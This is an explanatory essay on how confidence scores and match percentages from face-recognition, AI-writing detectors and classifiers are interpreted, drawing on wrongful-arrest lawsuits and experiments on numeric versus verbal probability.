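If the culprit's photograph would pass the threshold 90% of the time, the strength of the match is 0.9 divided by the false match rate of 0.00001, or 90,000, which is very strong evidence. But someone picked out of 10 million people starts with odds of about 1 to 10 million, and multiplying those odds by 90,000 still gives a probability of less than 1%. If a till receipt had already narrowed the suspects to 1,000 people, a match with one of them would bring the odds to about 90 to 1, or 99%. Other evidence can also count against a match. Someone who lives hundreds of miles from the crime and had no known reason to be there starts with worse odds than the average person in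 the gallery.

The example is simplified, since police are more likely to look at the top of the list than to draw a name at random. If the culprit is in the gallery and the picture is clear, the top candidate may well be the right one. But if the culprit isn't there, the top candidate is the innocent person who looks most like the culprit. The chance that the top candidate is right can't be higher than the chance that the culprit is in the gallery, which the police usually don't know.

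Raising the threshold would reduce false matches, but the software would also miss more culprits, especially in poor pictures. At a false match rate of 1 in 10 million, each search would still return about one innocent person.

The false match rate is also an average, and can differ between groups. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), the press release announcing Dillon's lawsuit, cites tests that found higher rates for people of colour, women, and older and younger people. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, a trade-press report on the case, reports that the top-ranked algorithms show very small differences in the latest US government tests. Where the rates differ, the same score is weaker evidence against someone in the group with the higher rate.

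A developer could turn similarity scores into confidence scores by collecting past searches and counting how often candidates with a given score, such as 93, were the right person. The result would apply only to searches with a similar gallery, similar picture quality and a similar chance that the culprit is in the gallery. The mole classifier had the same problem at the second hospital, but it is probably worse for police searches. When investigating a candidate produces no result, police often never learn whether that candidate was the right person.

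### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

On the night of 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The rest of this account comes from Dillon's amended complaint unless otherwise noted, so much of it is allegation.

An officer used a phone to photograph a computer screen showing the surveillance footage. In the photographs the man's face was small, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The investigator sent pictures to neighbouring police agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face-recognition search. On 15 December the investigator wrote in the case notes that the sergeant had reported a "93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away.

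Dillon's lawyers believe that the sergeant didn't tell the investigator how many candidates the search had returned, what the others had scored or how poor the picture was. It isn't clear which system the sergeant searched. The ACLU named the statewide system run by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in its June press release, but in its July complaint it no longer sues that office and leaves open which system was used. In 2022 the Pinellas system held over 38.5 million images. At the invented false match rate of 1 in 100,000, a search of that many images would return about 385 false matches, though some would be of the same people.

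The investigator phoned Dillon the day the result arrived. Dillon recalls the officer saying that they were looking at his mugshot and the footage and were "convinced" it was him. Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose.

In January 2024 another officer showed six photographs, including Dillon's, to the restaurant's manager. She had worked that night but had been too busy to see or hear everything the man did. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. The case file has no entries for six months after 19 January. On 31 July the investigator applied for an arrest warrant, quoting the 93% figure, and a judge signed it the next day.

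According to the complaint, the investigator left these facts out of the application:

- Licence-plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.
- The manager had described the man as a regular customer, and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away.
- Dillon had denied everything on the phone and described his scar.
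- The picture used for the search was poor.
- The department's own written policy treated face-recognition results as "strictly investigative leads".

A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August 2024. He spent the night in custody and pledged the title to his truck to get bail. Prosecutors dropped all charges on 24 October. According to a local news report cited by Biometric Update, they did so after Dillon sent text messages indicating that he had been at work as usual on the day of the crime. He sued in June 2026, and his lawyers filed the amended complaint in July.

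The dropped charges and the text of the warrant application are matters of record. Dillon alleges that the investigator left out evidence knowingly or recklessly, which is for the court to decide. The Jacksonville Beach police have said only that the decision to seek a warrant belongs to the State Attorney's Office. Two law-enforcement agencies involved in Florida's face-recognition searches have publicly rejected using a search result as grounds for arrest. The sheriff of Jacksonville said "that's not how it works" about an officer who offered only a face-recognition hit as probable cause. The Pinellas office said that results "are never 'matches'".

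### How much of Dillon's arrest the number explains

Dillon's lawyers argue that the chain of events would not have happened without the phrase "a 93% match on facial features". They believe that a high score gives officers a false sense of scientific certainty. The figure was prominent, appearing in both the notes and the warrant application, but there are several other possible causes of what happened.

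The word "match" implies an identification with or without a percentage, so the investigator might have done exactly the same if the sergeant had written "the software found a match". The investigator's own comparison of the mugshot with the footage may also have influenced the decision. The two faces presumably looked alike, because the software had searched for a face like the one in the footage. People are also not very good at comparing faces. The complaint cites average error rates of about 30% for professional face examiners in simulated searches.

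The photo line-up probably mattered a great deal, and it was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Officers choose the other photographs in a line-up to resemble the suspect. Here, software had selected the suspect because he resembled the person in the footage, so the manager was likely to pick him whether or not he was guilty.

Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 80% of the time and an innocent suspect who came from an ordinary tip 10% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by 8, which raises a 1% chance to about 7%. If the suspect came from the software instead, an innocent one is a lookalike, and the witness might pick him 60% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds by only 1.3, which raises the 1% chance to about 1.3%. A judge who treats the software and the witness as independent sources gives the line-up far too much weight. According to the complaint, a witness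 picked the software's wrong candidate from a line-up in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests that followed false matches in the United States.

The omitted evidence is another explanation for the arrest. If the judge had known about the licence-plate search and the regular customer, the judge might have refused the warrant despite the 93%. Dillon's lawyers also make this argument, which is compatible with their claim about the number because an arrest can have several necessary causes. Biometric Update puts most of the blame on police procedure, because standard practice forbids an arrest based only on a face match.

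Two other cases from the same sheriff's office offer a little evidence of how much such scores matter. In March 2026 it arrested Jalil Richardson of North Carolina after a line-up and what its staff called an "85% match", and he spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. In 2015, according to the complaint, an analyst there identified Willie Allen Lynch as the likely culprit in a fifty-dollar crack cocaine case even though the software had given the match a low score. Police arrested Lynch, who maintains that the match was false. An analyst or officer can therefore rely on a result without a high score. The 93% may still have contributed to Dillon's arrest, but this is a reason to doubt that the number alone caused it.

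### Jason Killinger and the "100 percent match"

Eight months passed between the search and the arrest in Dillon's case, but the police officer in Jason Killinger's case had to decide within about an hour. The most detailed account is *Complaint* (Keyser-Cooper, 2025), written by Killinger's lawyer, which quotes at length from the officer's body camera footage. These quotations are better evidence than its conclusions about the officer's motives.

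Killinger, a UPS lorry driver, was leaving the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, early on 17 September 2023. The casino's face-recognition system had flagged him as a man the casino had banned months earlier for sleeping on the premises, identified in court papers as M.E. A guard looked at Killinger's driving licence and apologised for bothering him, but moments later other guards handcuffed him.

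The guards told the officer who arrived that the software had found a 100 percent match. The officer had Killinger's licence and a copy of M.E.'s, and a records check confirmed both were valid. The faces were similar, but M.E. was five years older, weighed 50 pounds less and had hazel eyes where Killinger's were blue. Killinger also had a bank card and a casino loyalty card in his name, and offered to show a pay stub from his vehicle. The officer still suspected that Killinger had a contact at the licensing office who supplied false documents. After phoning a supervisor, who advised an arrest and a fingerprint check, the officer took Killinger to jail. His fingerprints confirmed his identity. He had spent about eleven hours in custody.

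A casino system compares every visitor with a list of banned people, so its base rate works differently from that of a police search. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 people visit in a day and the list has 1,000 faces. With a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, those 10 million comparisons would produce about 100 false alarms. If five banned people came in and the software caught them all, about one alarm in twenty would be right. A casino would no doubt raise the threshold long before false alarms reached 100 a day. At a false match rate of 1 in 10 million, there would be one false alarm a day, and if the software still caught all five banned people, about 83% of alarms would be right. The screen could show "100 percent" for an alarm at either threshold.

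Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* correctly objects that no algorithm can match a person with 100 percent certainty, but a similarity score can still reach the top of its scale, or round up to it, when two different people look very alike.

The body-camera quotations are unusually direct evidence that the software's result affected the officer, in what looks very much like automation bias. The officer repeated the 100 percent figure to five people, including the supervisor and Killinger. At the jail, the officer told a staff member that they more or less believed Killinger, but that the software's result contradicted him.

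It is harder to tell whether the officer trusted the percentage or the technology. The officer called the software "fancy" and "pretty cool", and said such systems were usually good and had helped catch murder suspects. The officer also thought the two licence photographs looked like the same man, and joked that the computer had reached the same conclusion as their "feeble human brain".

Police practice also encouraged the officer to rely on the match. The officer testified, according to Biometric Update, that Reno police customarily accepted face matches from reputable businesses as identification, and the department had no policy on the technology. City lawyers' filings suggest that officers thought the Peppermill system so reliable that they asked the casino to help identify suspects. The officer also told Killinger that police could issue a citation instead of making an arrest only if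 they could establish the person's identity. The two licences, the supervisor and this rule would have been the same if the officer had heard only the word "match", without a percentage.

According to the amended complaint, the officer testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened, because a face match needs corroboration and there was none. In late March, Judge Miranda Du allowed Killinger to add the city of Reno as a defendant in the lawsuit. According to Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*, she also held that the officer has qualified immunity for the arrest itself. Qualified immunity protects officials from suits for damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The claims against the officer for excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabricated evidence continued, and the casino had already settled separately.

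In September, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit* (Burt, 2026) reported that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, had since taken up Killinger's cause. The case was still open in mid-October, and *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) reported that the city's liability depends on how it trained its officers.

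### A court's view of a match with nothing behind it

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky addressed whether a match alone can justify an arrest, a question that Dillon's case also raises. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, who denies wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss the case.

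On 6 November, Judge S. Chad Meredith let the wrongful-arrest suit proceed. The judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted from Reuters in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The judge also found good reason to believe that the detective would not have obtained a warrant if they had fully explained how they settled on Osorio.

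At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so the court has not found that the detective relied on the match alone. The ruling denies qualified immunity only for now, and it doesn't bind courts in Florida or Nevada. The Reno officer did get immunity for the arrest, but had made it on the spot with a supervisor's approval, while the Kentucky detective had time to investigate and applied for a warrant.

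The model policy of the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet requires the investigator to establish through other evidence that the matched person is the perpetrator, whether the match is 70% or 99%. In terms of Bayes' rule, the policy requires evidence that changes the starting odds.

The Osorio case is also a useful comparison because the published accounts mention no percentage. *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that the search returned an old booking photograph of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and a different man's Facebook profile. This is a newsletter article and a weaker source than the others, but if it is correct, the detective could see that at least one of the two results was wrong. The software may have displayed a score that nobody has reported, but on the public record, the detective may have relied on a false match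 without any number.

### When the percentage is a share of an essay

Software that looks for AI-written text in students' work produces another percentage that is easy to misread. Turnitin, which many universities use, defines its AI-writing percentage as the share of a submission's qualifying text that its model judges to be AI-generated. Qualifying text is ordinary prose, not tables, bullet points and the like. If a 2,000-word report contains 1,000 words of prose and the software flags 300 of them, the score is 30%, although the flagged words are only 15% of the report.

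A teacher who sees 30% could take it to mean a 30% chance that the student cheated. That chance depends on how often the software flags honest work and how many students use AI. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 students used AI, and the software flags 80 of them and 9 of the other 900 by giving them a score of at least 20%. A flagged student then has about a 90% chance of having used AI. If only 20 of the students had used AI, the software would, at the same rates, flag 16 of them and about 10 others, and the chance would be 62%.

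In both cases the chance is well above 30%, so a teacher who read the score as a probability would be too lenient. At the top of the scale, the same reading could make the teacher too harsh. A score of 100% means that the software flagged all the prose, and an honest student with a very regular style might get one. Even a correct flag doesn't establish cheating, because some courses allow AI tools. Turnitin tells teachers not to use the score as the sole basis for action against a student.

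Similarity scores and text shares therefore need different corrections. Someone interpreting a 93% match needs to know the false match rate, the size of the gallery and the other evidence about the person. Someone interpreting a 30% AI-writing score needs to know how often honest essays score that high and how common AI use is in the class.

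## Why a number can seem more authoritative than a word

In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" in reports. Analysts had to use terms such as "likely" or "probable" instead. Defenders of such rules often say that readers will mistake a judgement of 65% for a measurement, a worry much like the one about an AI system that reports 83% confidence. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) call this claim the "illusions of rigor" thesis, and their experiments mostly contradict it.

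There are several explanations for why a number might impress people more than a word. Some have good experimental support when a person is speaking, but at least one seems to fail when a machine produces the number.

### What listeners infer from the last digit

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate, which includes being as exact as the occasion needs and claiming only what they have grounds for. A listener who assumes cooperation and hears "83%" rather than "about 80%" will infer that the speaker had some reason for the extra precision.

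Ulmer and colleagues review evidence that people tend to treat any multiple of five as a round number, so they hear "a 65% chance of rain" as an approximation and 52% as an exact figure. People usually accept 52 being reported as 50, but reporting 50 as 52 can seem misleading. A confidence score of 85% would then seem like a rough estimate and 83% like a calculated one, even if both were based on the same evidence. Listeners may also find unnecessary precision pedantic.

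*How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* by Zhang and Schwarz (2012) found in experiments that consumers had more confidence in an estimate given in finer units, such as days instead of years. The effect disappeared when they doubted that the communicator was being cooperative, which suggests that they were drawing a conclusion about the communicator and not simply responding to the digits.

Treating a precise number as a sign of knowledge is often sensible. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that when people gave estimates under uncertainty, more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and the people giving them tended to be more confident. Precision also carried information beyond people's stated confidence.

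In software, the number of decimal places in a score doesn't depend on how much evidence supports it. The mole classifier's softmax formula produces a long string of decimals however little evidence there is, and a developer decides how many to display. The same output could appear as 83%, 83.1% or 83.06%.

People may already discount the precision of machine-generated numbers. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) found that a number's precision had no influence when they presented the number as the result of an automated procedure, which has no intention to communicate, or when the precision was irrelevant to the estimate participants had to make. If the first result holds for AI, the 3 in a classifier's 83% carries no extra weight, and much of the worry about false precision goes away.

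The result may not extend to chatbots, which weren't in wide use in 2013. A chatbot answers questions in ordinary sentences such as "I'm 83% sure", and Ulmer and colleagues note that people tend to perceive language models as human. Readers might well apply the rules of conversation to that sentence but not to a figure beside a photograph of a mole. The experiment also varied only how precise the numbers were, so it didn't test whether an automated "83%" impresses people more than an automated "probably".

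### Precision as a sign of confidence

Exact figures can also make a speaker seem more confident. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested this in two experiments published in 2014. In the first, volunteers read answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions, some exact (2,611 miles) and others round (2,600), and rated how confident each person was. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, volunteers judged the people who gave more exact answers to be more confident.

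InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that in the second experiment, 163 paid participants played a game like the television show *The Price Is Right*. They guessed what items cost, with suggestions from an audience, and chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had said something like $63 to those who had said $60. This is stronger evidence than the ratings because participants acted on their impression.

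Both experiments varied the precision of the answer itself. In "benign, 83%", the answer is "benign" and 83% is the system's stated confidence in it, so extra digits can't easily make the system seem more confident. At most, they could suggest that someone worked out the confidence carefully, and neither experiment tested whether they do.

People often treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of competence, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found limits to this habit. It divided people by their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz in which the answer that comes to mind first is usually wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, but high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the context suggested that the situation was predictable. Forecasters who made several predictions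 could also seem more expert by varying their confidence between them, even if their average confidence was lower. If the same holds for AI, a system that shows 99% on every case might impress some users less than one whose scores range from 55% to 95%.

*Context, precision, and social perception* compared ways of reporting a length of time, such as "forty-nine minutes" and "around fifty minutes", and found in two experiments that the impression a speaker makes depends on the situation as well as the precision.

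### A stated confidence can weaken a claim

Many AI systems could give an answer with no indication of confidence. A number may look less authoritative next to a flat answer of that kind than next to "probably".

Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, ran nine studies with 2,784 participants on the effect of adding that a claim is certain. In the first, people imagined two locals in a pub. Alfred says that one town is 50 miles away, and Bruno says, "I am certain that the distance" to another town is 50 miles. When asked who seemed more confident, 58% chose Alfred.

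Teigen and Juanchich's explanation is that people say "I am certain it is raining" only when there is some doubt about it. When a speaker mentions certainty, listeners therefore infer that the matter is open to dispute and that a person has made a judgement, whereas a plain statement sounds like a report of fact. Across the studies, participants often assumed that plain estimates rested more on evidence and "certain" ones more on judgement or guesswork. They also considered "it is certain" more credible than "I am certain".

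If confidence scores work the same way, adding "83%" to "benign" could make the output look less objective, because it shows that the system may be wrong and that "benign" is an estimate. This fits a 2020 paper by van der Bles and colleagues, which, according to the forum post *Paper summary*, found that giving the uncertainty around a figure in numbers made people less confident in the figure. But the Bruno example uses the word "certain" about a person, so it may not apply to a percentage from an AI system. Teigen and Juanchich point out that people more often use numerical probabilities for chance in the outside world, such as the weather, than for their own state of mind, so a percentage might sound more like a measurement than "I am certain" does. The wording of the interface could also matter, with "I'm 83% confident" sounding more like an opinion than "probability: 83%".

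### Numerical and verbal forecasts after the event

A forecaster's credibility also depends on what happens afterwards. Experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark found that forecasters whose predictions turned out badly kept more credibility if they had said "20%" than if they had said "unlikely". Before people learned the outcome, the choice between number and word made no significant difference to credibility. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) suspected that this result depended on the particular cases used, so they tested a fuller set.

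Their 258 participants imagined asking a financial adviser about a fictional stock. The adviser said that a substantial rise was "unlikely" or "likely", or that it had "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance". Participants then imagined following the forecast, learned whether the stock had gone up or down, and rated the adviser's accuracy, the credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how far they would trust the adviser in future. A second experiment repeated this with 601 people and used 25% and 75%. The pattern was the same both times:

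| Forecast of a rise | What the stock did | More credible format |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely", or about 20–25% | Rose | Number |
| "Unlikely", or about 20–25% | Fell | Word |
| "Likely", or about 70–75% | Rose | No difference |
| "Likely", or about 70–75% | Fell | No difference |

Collins and Mandel explain why forecasters get different amounts of credit and blame for words and numbers by the advice people read into a forecast. Saying that a stock is "unlikely" to rise draws attention to it not rising, so it sounds like a recommendation not to buy, whereas "a 20% chance" draws attention to a possible rise and leaves the recommendation unclear. Forecasters get more credit for a clear recommendation when it works out and more blame when it doesn't. "Likely" and "a 70% chance" both suggest buying, so the two formats don't differ in this way.

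Numbers therefore brought more credibility than words only when a low forecast turned out wrong. An AI score of 83% is closest to the forecasts where format made no difference. Format might matter for a low score, though. If software rates melanoma as "unlikely" and the patient turns out to have it, the doctor may lose more trust in the software than if it had shown "17%". The experiments used one story about a stock and a human adviser, so this is only a guess about medicine.

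The second experiment also found that numbers made the probability clearer. On average, people took "unlikely" to mean 48% and "likely" to mean 63%. People may prefer numbers simply because they want to know what the speaker means, not because numbers give an illusion of rigour.

### What people expect of a machine

People may expect a machine to be more impartial than a person, who can have a grudge or a career to protect. If they do, a number would seem more authoritative because it came from an AI. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) is the best recent evidence on how the source changes people's impressions, but it concerns confidence and competence, not impartiality.

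Participants watched another agent make a series of choices and rated how confident the agent seemed in each one, from 0 to 100. In most of the seven experiments the agent had to say which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The researchers told participants that they were watching either another person or a machine, and used the same rules to generate both agents' accuracy and response times. The average ratings were:

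| Task, and description of the machine | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern, "robot" with human-like timing | 54 | 46 |
| Faint pattern, "robot" with fast, regular timing | 64 | 52 |
| Faint pattern, "computer algorithm" | 57 | 48 |
| Which country has more people, "computer algorithm" | 63 | 59 |
| Which emotion a face shows, "computer algorithm" | 70 | 70 |

In the third row, the displays were identical except for the label. People also rated the machine as more trustworthy and competent in the first four tasks. In a separate experiment, they changed their own answers more often on its advice. The machine's overall advantage disappeared for emotions, which are harder to settle objectively.

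In a final experiment to find the cause, participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. They then rated the confidence of both on new trials, where each was right about 65% of the time. They gave the algorithm that had done better earlier an average rating of 59, and the other 55. So people seem to attribute more confidence to agents they believe are more accurate, and may rate machines' confidence highly on tasks they think machines are good at.

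None of the agents stated a percentage, so people had to guess how confident each one was. A confidence score would replace that guess. A displayed 83% might raise the confidence that people attribute to a system, or lower it if they had assumed that the system was sure. The experiments also didn't measure whether the machine seemed impartial. Someone could think a program is very accurate at spotting patterns and still think it is biased against certain people.

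### Evidence that has no number

A number can also draw attention away from other evidence. In 1971 Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor, argued against using probability calculations in criminal trials. Evidence with a figure attached is easier to include in a calculation than doubts about a witness's honesty. Tribe thought jurors would concentrate on the numerical evidence and give too little weight to the rest, while the result would look more complete than it was.

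Tribe discussed the trial of Malcolm and Janet Collins for a robbery in Los Angeles. Witnesses had described a blonde woman with a ponytail and a bearded Black man in a partly yellow car. The prosecutor assumed a probability for each feature, multiplied them and told the jury that only one couple in 12 million would fit. California's Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1968. The prosecutor had no evidence for the individual probabilities, and his calculation left out the chance that the witnesses were mistaken or that the beard was false, which nobody had estimated. A 5% chance of that would be 600,000 times as large as one in 12 million.

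Jason Killinger's arrest in Reno fits this account, because the officer gave the software's "100 percent" more weight than evidence that had no number, such as the eye colour and the bank card. The word "match" alone might have had the same effect, though. Tribe did not run an experiment to test his argument about how jurors would reason.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to calculation when outsiders distrust them and they can't rely on their own authority. A rule that produces a figure seems fair and impersonal, so it lets officials reach a decision without appearing to have made it themselves. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed stricter methods for weighing the costs and benefits of dams and harbours as rival agencies and hostile businesses challenged its projects. Nineteenth-century British actuaries, whose standing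 was more secure, resisted fixed rules and told Parliament that their work needed expert judgement.

On Porter's account, someone may use a score without believing that it is accurate. A claims handler who has to justify a refusal can point to a score of 83% more easily than to a hunch. The score then changes the decision because it gives the handler a defence, and a survey of how objective handlers find the score could miss this effect.

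### Testing the illusion of rigour

Friedman and colleagues tested whether numbers mislead decision makers. They reasoned that if a figure makes a judgement seem better founded than it is, people should behave differently when they see one. They might support proposed actions more because the evidence seems firmer. They might approve more of good prospects and less of bad ones. Or they might see less need to gather more information before acting.

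The study involved 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online. In its first experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or programme of aid to local forces. Each scenario had a pessimistic, a neutral and an optimistic version. Some participants saw the odds in words and others as percentages. In one version of the rescue, analysts thought it "likely", or 65% likely, that the hostages were in a certain compound, and "very likely", or 80% likely, that special forces could get them out alive if they were there. Participants rated on seven-point scales how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

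Seeing percentages instead of words changed average support for acting by this many points:

| | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants (1,458) | −0.39 | −0.75 | −0.16 | −0.45 |
| Main sample of officials (208) | −0.10 | −0.39 | −0.04 | −0.10 |

Online, the overall drop was highly statistically significant, but the optimistic scenarios showed no clear change. None of the four differences in the table was significant in the main sample of officials. A second group of 199 officials saw only the neutral rescue scenario, and their support fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers.

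Percentages also made people more willing to wait for more information, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if they treated 65% as final. In the second group of officials, support for delay rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Numbers didn't increase support for action, and they didn't strengthen reactions in both directions, since the largest effect was in the neutral scenarios. All three predictions of the illusions-of-rigor thesis therefore failed.

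It isn't clear why. Participants didn't seem to find the numbers confusing, as they reported slightly more confidence in their decisions when given numbers, although the difference wasn't significant. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether people were weighing the risks more carefully or simply disliked basing such decisions on numerical judgements.

Part of the answer may be that participants read the words and numbers as different probabilities. Friedman and colleagues cite an older review of how people interpret such words, which puts "likely" at 69%, "very likely" at 85% and "unlikely" at 16%. Someone who read the neutral rescue scenario that way would put the chance of a successful rescue at 0.69 × 0.85, or about 59%, while the numerical version gives 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%. The chance of harming civilians would rise from 16% to the stated 35%. The percentages would then lower support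 because they described a worse plan. The verbal version did show where each term lay on a seven-step scale, which should have reduced the difference. Collins and Mandel's participants took "unlikely" to mean 48%, so the verbal version could also have made harm to civilians seem more likely than the numerical version did.

The experiment has other limits as evidence about AI. Its forecasts came from human analysts, and the rescue scenario told everyone that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. That warning may have prevented an illusion of rigour, and a screen that shows "83%" seldom includes one. Participants also saw only multiples of five, which people tend to read as approximate. Friedman and colleagues measured what participants wanted to do, but didn't ask how objective or scientific the estimates seemed. Participants might have found the percentages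 more rigorous and still become more cautious, because the percentages made the risks explicit.

Even so, the result is strong evidence against assuming that a number automatically makes people more willing to act. The effect was in the same direction among online participants and in the second group of officials, and there was no sign of the opposite effect in the main sample of officials.

### The people who have to write the number

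Numbers did cause a problem for people who had to give them. In the second experiment, the main sample of officials and a group of online participants answered 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some gave percentages and others chose from seven verbal terms. To compare them fairly, the researchers converted both kinds of answer to the same set of values before calculating Brier scores.

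Officials who gave percentages did 14% worse than those who used words, and the gap online was 11%. The main reason was overconfidence. Officials' estimates were on average 26 points away from 50% when they used numbers and 19 points away when they used words. The problem was mostly among the weakest performers, and the better half of each sample showed no significant difference.

Some of the gap may come from how the researchers converted the words into numbers. They divided the scale into seven equal parts, so "remote" covered everything up to 14%. A participant might have used it only for much smaller chances, and would then have been scored as less extreme than they meant to be. With other ways of converting the words, the gap shrank to between 4% and 8% but remained significant. An AI tool that asks users to enter their own confidence as a percentage could therefore make some of them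 overconfident, whatever score it shows them.

### Words for persuading, numbers for informing

Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, found that people who want to persuade choose words over numbers, the opposite of what we would expect if numbers carried more authority. In their first study, online participants knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box and had to tell someone else. Each wrote a numerical message, such as "66 percent", and picked a verbal one, such as "it is probable", then chose which to send. Some senders earned money for making the receiver's guess accurate, and others for making it high or low.

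Senders with a reason to be accurate chose words 14% of the time. An incentive to persuade raised that share by 25 percentage points. In a second study, academic researchers described the results of economics papers to government policymakers. The researchers chose words 13% of the time when they had a reason to be accurate, and an incentive to persuade raised the share by 29 points.

Senders who wanted to persuade seem to have favoured words because words are vague. Someone who knows the chance is 61% and wants the receiver to think it is higher would have to lie to write "66 percent", but can write "probable" and claim to have meant 61%. These senders also favoured ranges over single figures, which gave them similar leeway. Some exaggerated their numbers too. In the first study, senders with an incentive to make the receiver's guess high reported figures about 11 points higher than those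 with a reason to be accurate.

Verbal messages also moved receivers' guesses further in the direction the sender wanted than numerical ones did. In the first study, most of this effect remained even when receivers knew what the sender stood to gain. So people have some reason to treat a number from a person as more candid than words.

People in these studies were more candid when they gave numbers, largely because many people dislike stating a false figure outright. That may not apply to a language model, which generates its "95%" like the rest of its text, so readers can't count on the same safeguard. Readers who have learned that experts' exact numbers usually deserve trust could be misled if they trust the model's figure in the same way.

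### Whether a percentage makes AI look objective

None of these studies compared how objective an AI's output seemed with and without a percentage. Colombatto and Fleming varied whether the source was a machine but showed no percentages. Friedman and colleagues varied the percentages but used human analysts. Teigen and Juanchich came closest by asking whether a statement seemed to rest on evidence or judgement, and they found that expressing confidence made the statement seem less objective. The claim that "83%" makes an AI's answer look more objective is therefore a plausible inference, but there is some evidence against it.

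## How a confidence score changes decisions and errors

A confidence score's effect on decisions is easier to measure than its effect on how objective AI output looks, which remains unsettled. Researchers give people tasks with known answers, show them an AI's advice with a confidence score, and count the mistakes. In some experiments, the scores led people to accept wrong advice or reject correct advice. In others, the scores improved decisions, and in one tournament, expert players hardly used them.

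### Answer, see the advice, answer again

In the usual experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer and its confidence score, and then keeps the first answer or changes it. Researchers often script the AI so they can choose how often it is wrong and how high a confidence score it shows with its wrong answers.

A person who already agrees with the AI has little to decide, so most of the information comes from disagreements. Suppose someone answers 100 questions with two options each and gets 70 right. The AI gets 80 right, and the two make their mistakes independently. They will both be right on 56 questions and both wrong on 6, which leaves 38 disagreements. The person might handle them like this:

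| | Switches to the AI's answer | Keeps own answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (24) | 18 | 6 (underreliance) |
| AI is wrong (14) | 5 (overreliance) | 9 |

The person ends up with 83 right answers (56 + 18 + 9), more than the person or the AI got alone. The five overreliance errors are 5% of all questions, 25% of the AI's wrong answers, or 36% of the cases where the AI was wrong and the person had been right. Papers use different denominators, so their rates are hard to compare.

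A confidence score is also less reliable when the person disagrees with the AI. The AI in this example is right 80% of the time overall, but in only 24 of the 38 disagreements, or 63%. A fairly competent person's disagreement is evidence against the AI's answer, and the score doesn't take it into account. On the same assumptions, the chance that a perfectly calibrated "83%" is right falls to 68% when someone who is right 70% of the time disagrees, and to 50% when that person is right 83% of the time. Someone who reads 83% as the AI's chance of being right in this dispute will switch to its answer too readily.

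### Better-placed trust without better decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to guess whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about the person, such as age and occupation, and how many out of 10 people with each characteristic earned more than that. They earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

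Half of the participants also saw the model's confidence, worded as "correct N times out of 10" for similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures matched the model's accuracy. Some participants saw the model's prediction, while others had to choose, without seeing it, whether to hand the decision to the model, which is a stricter test of trust.

The researchers wanted people to be about as good at the task as the model. They criticised a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. With a gap that large, almost anything that makes people follow the AI will improve their results. The features Lai and Tan tested did improve results, but they made people more willing to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong.

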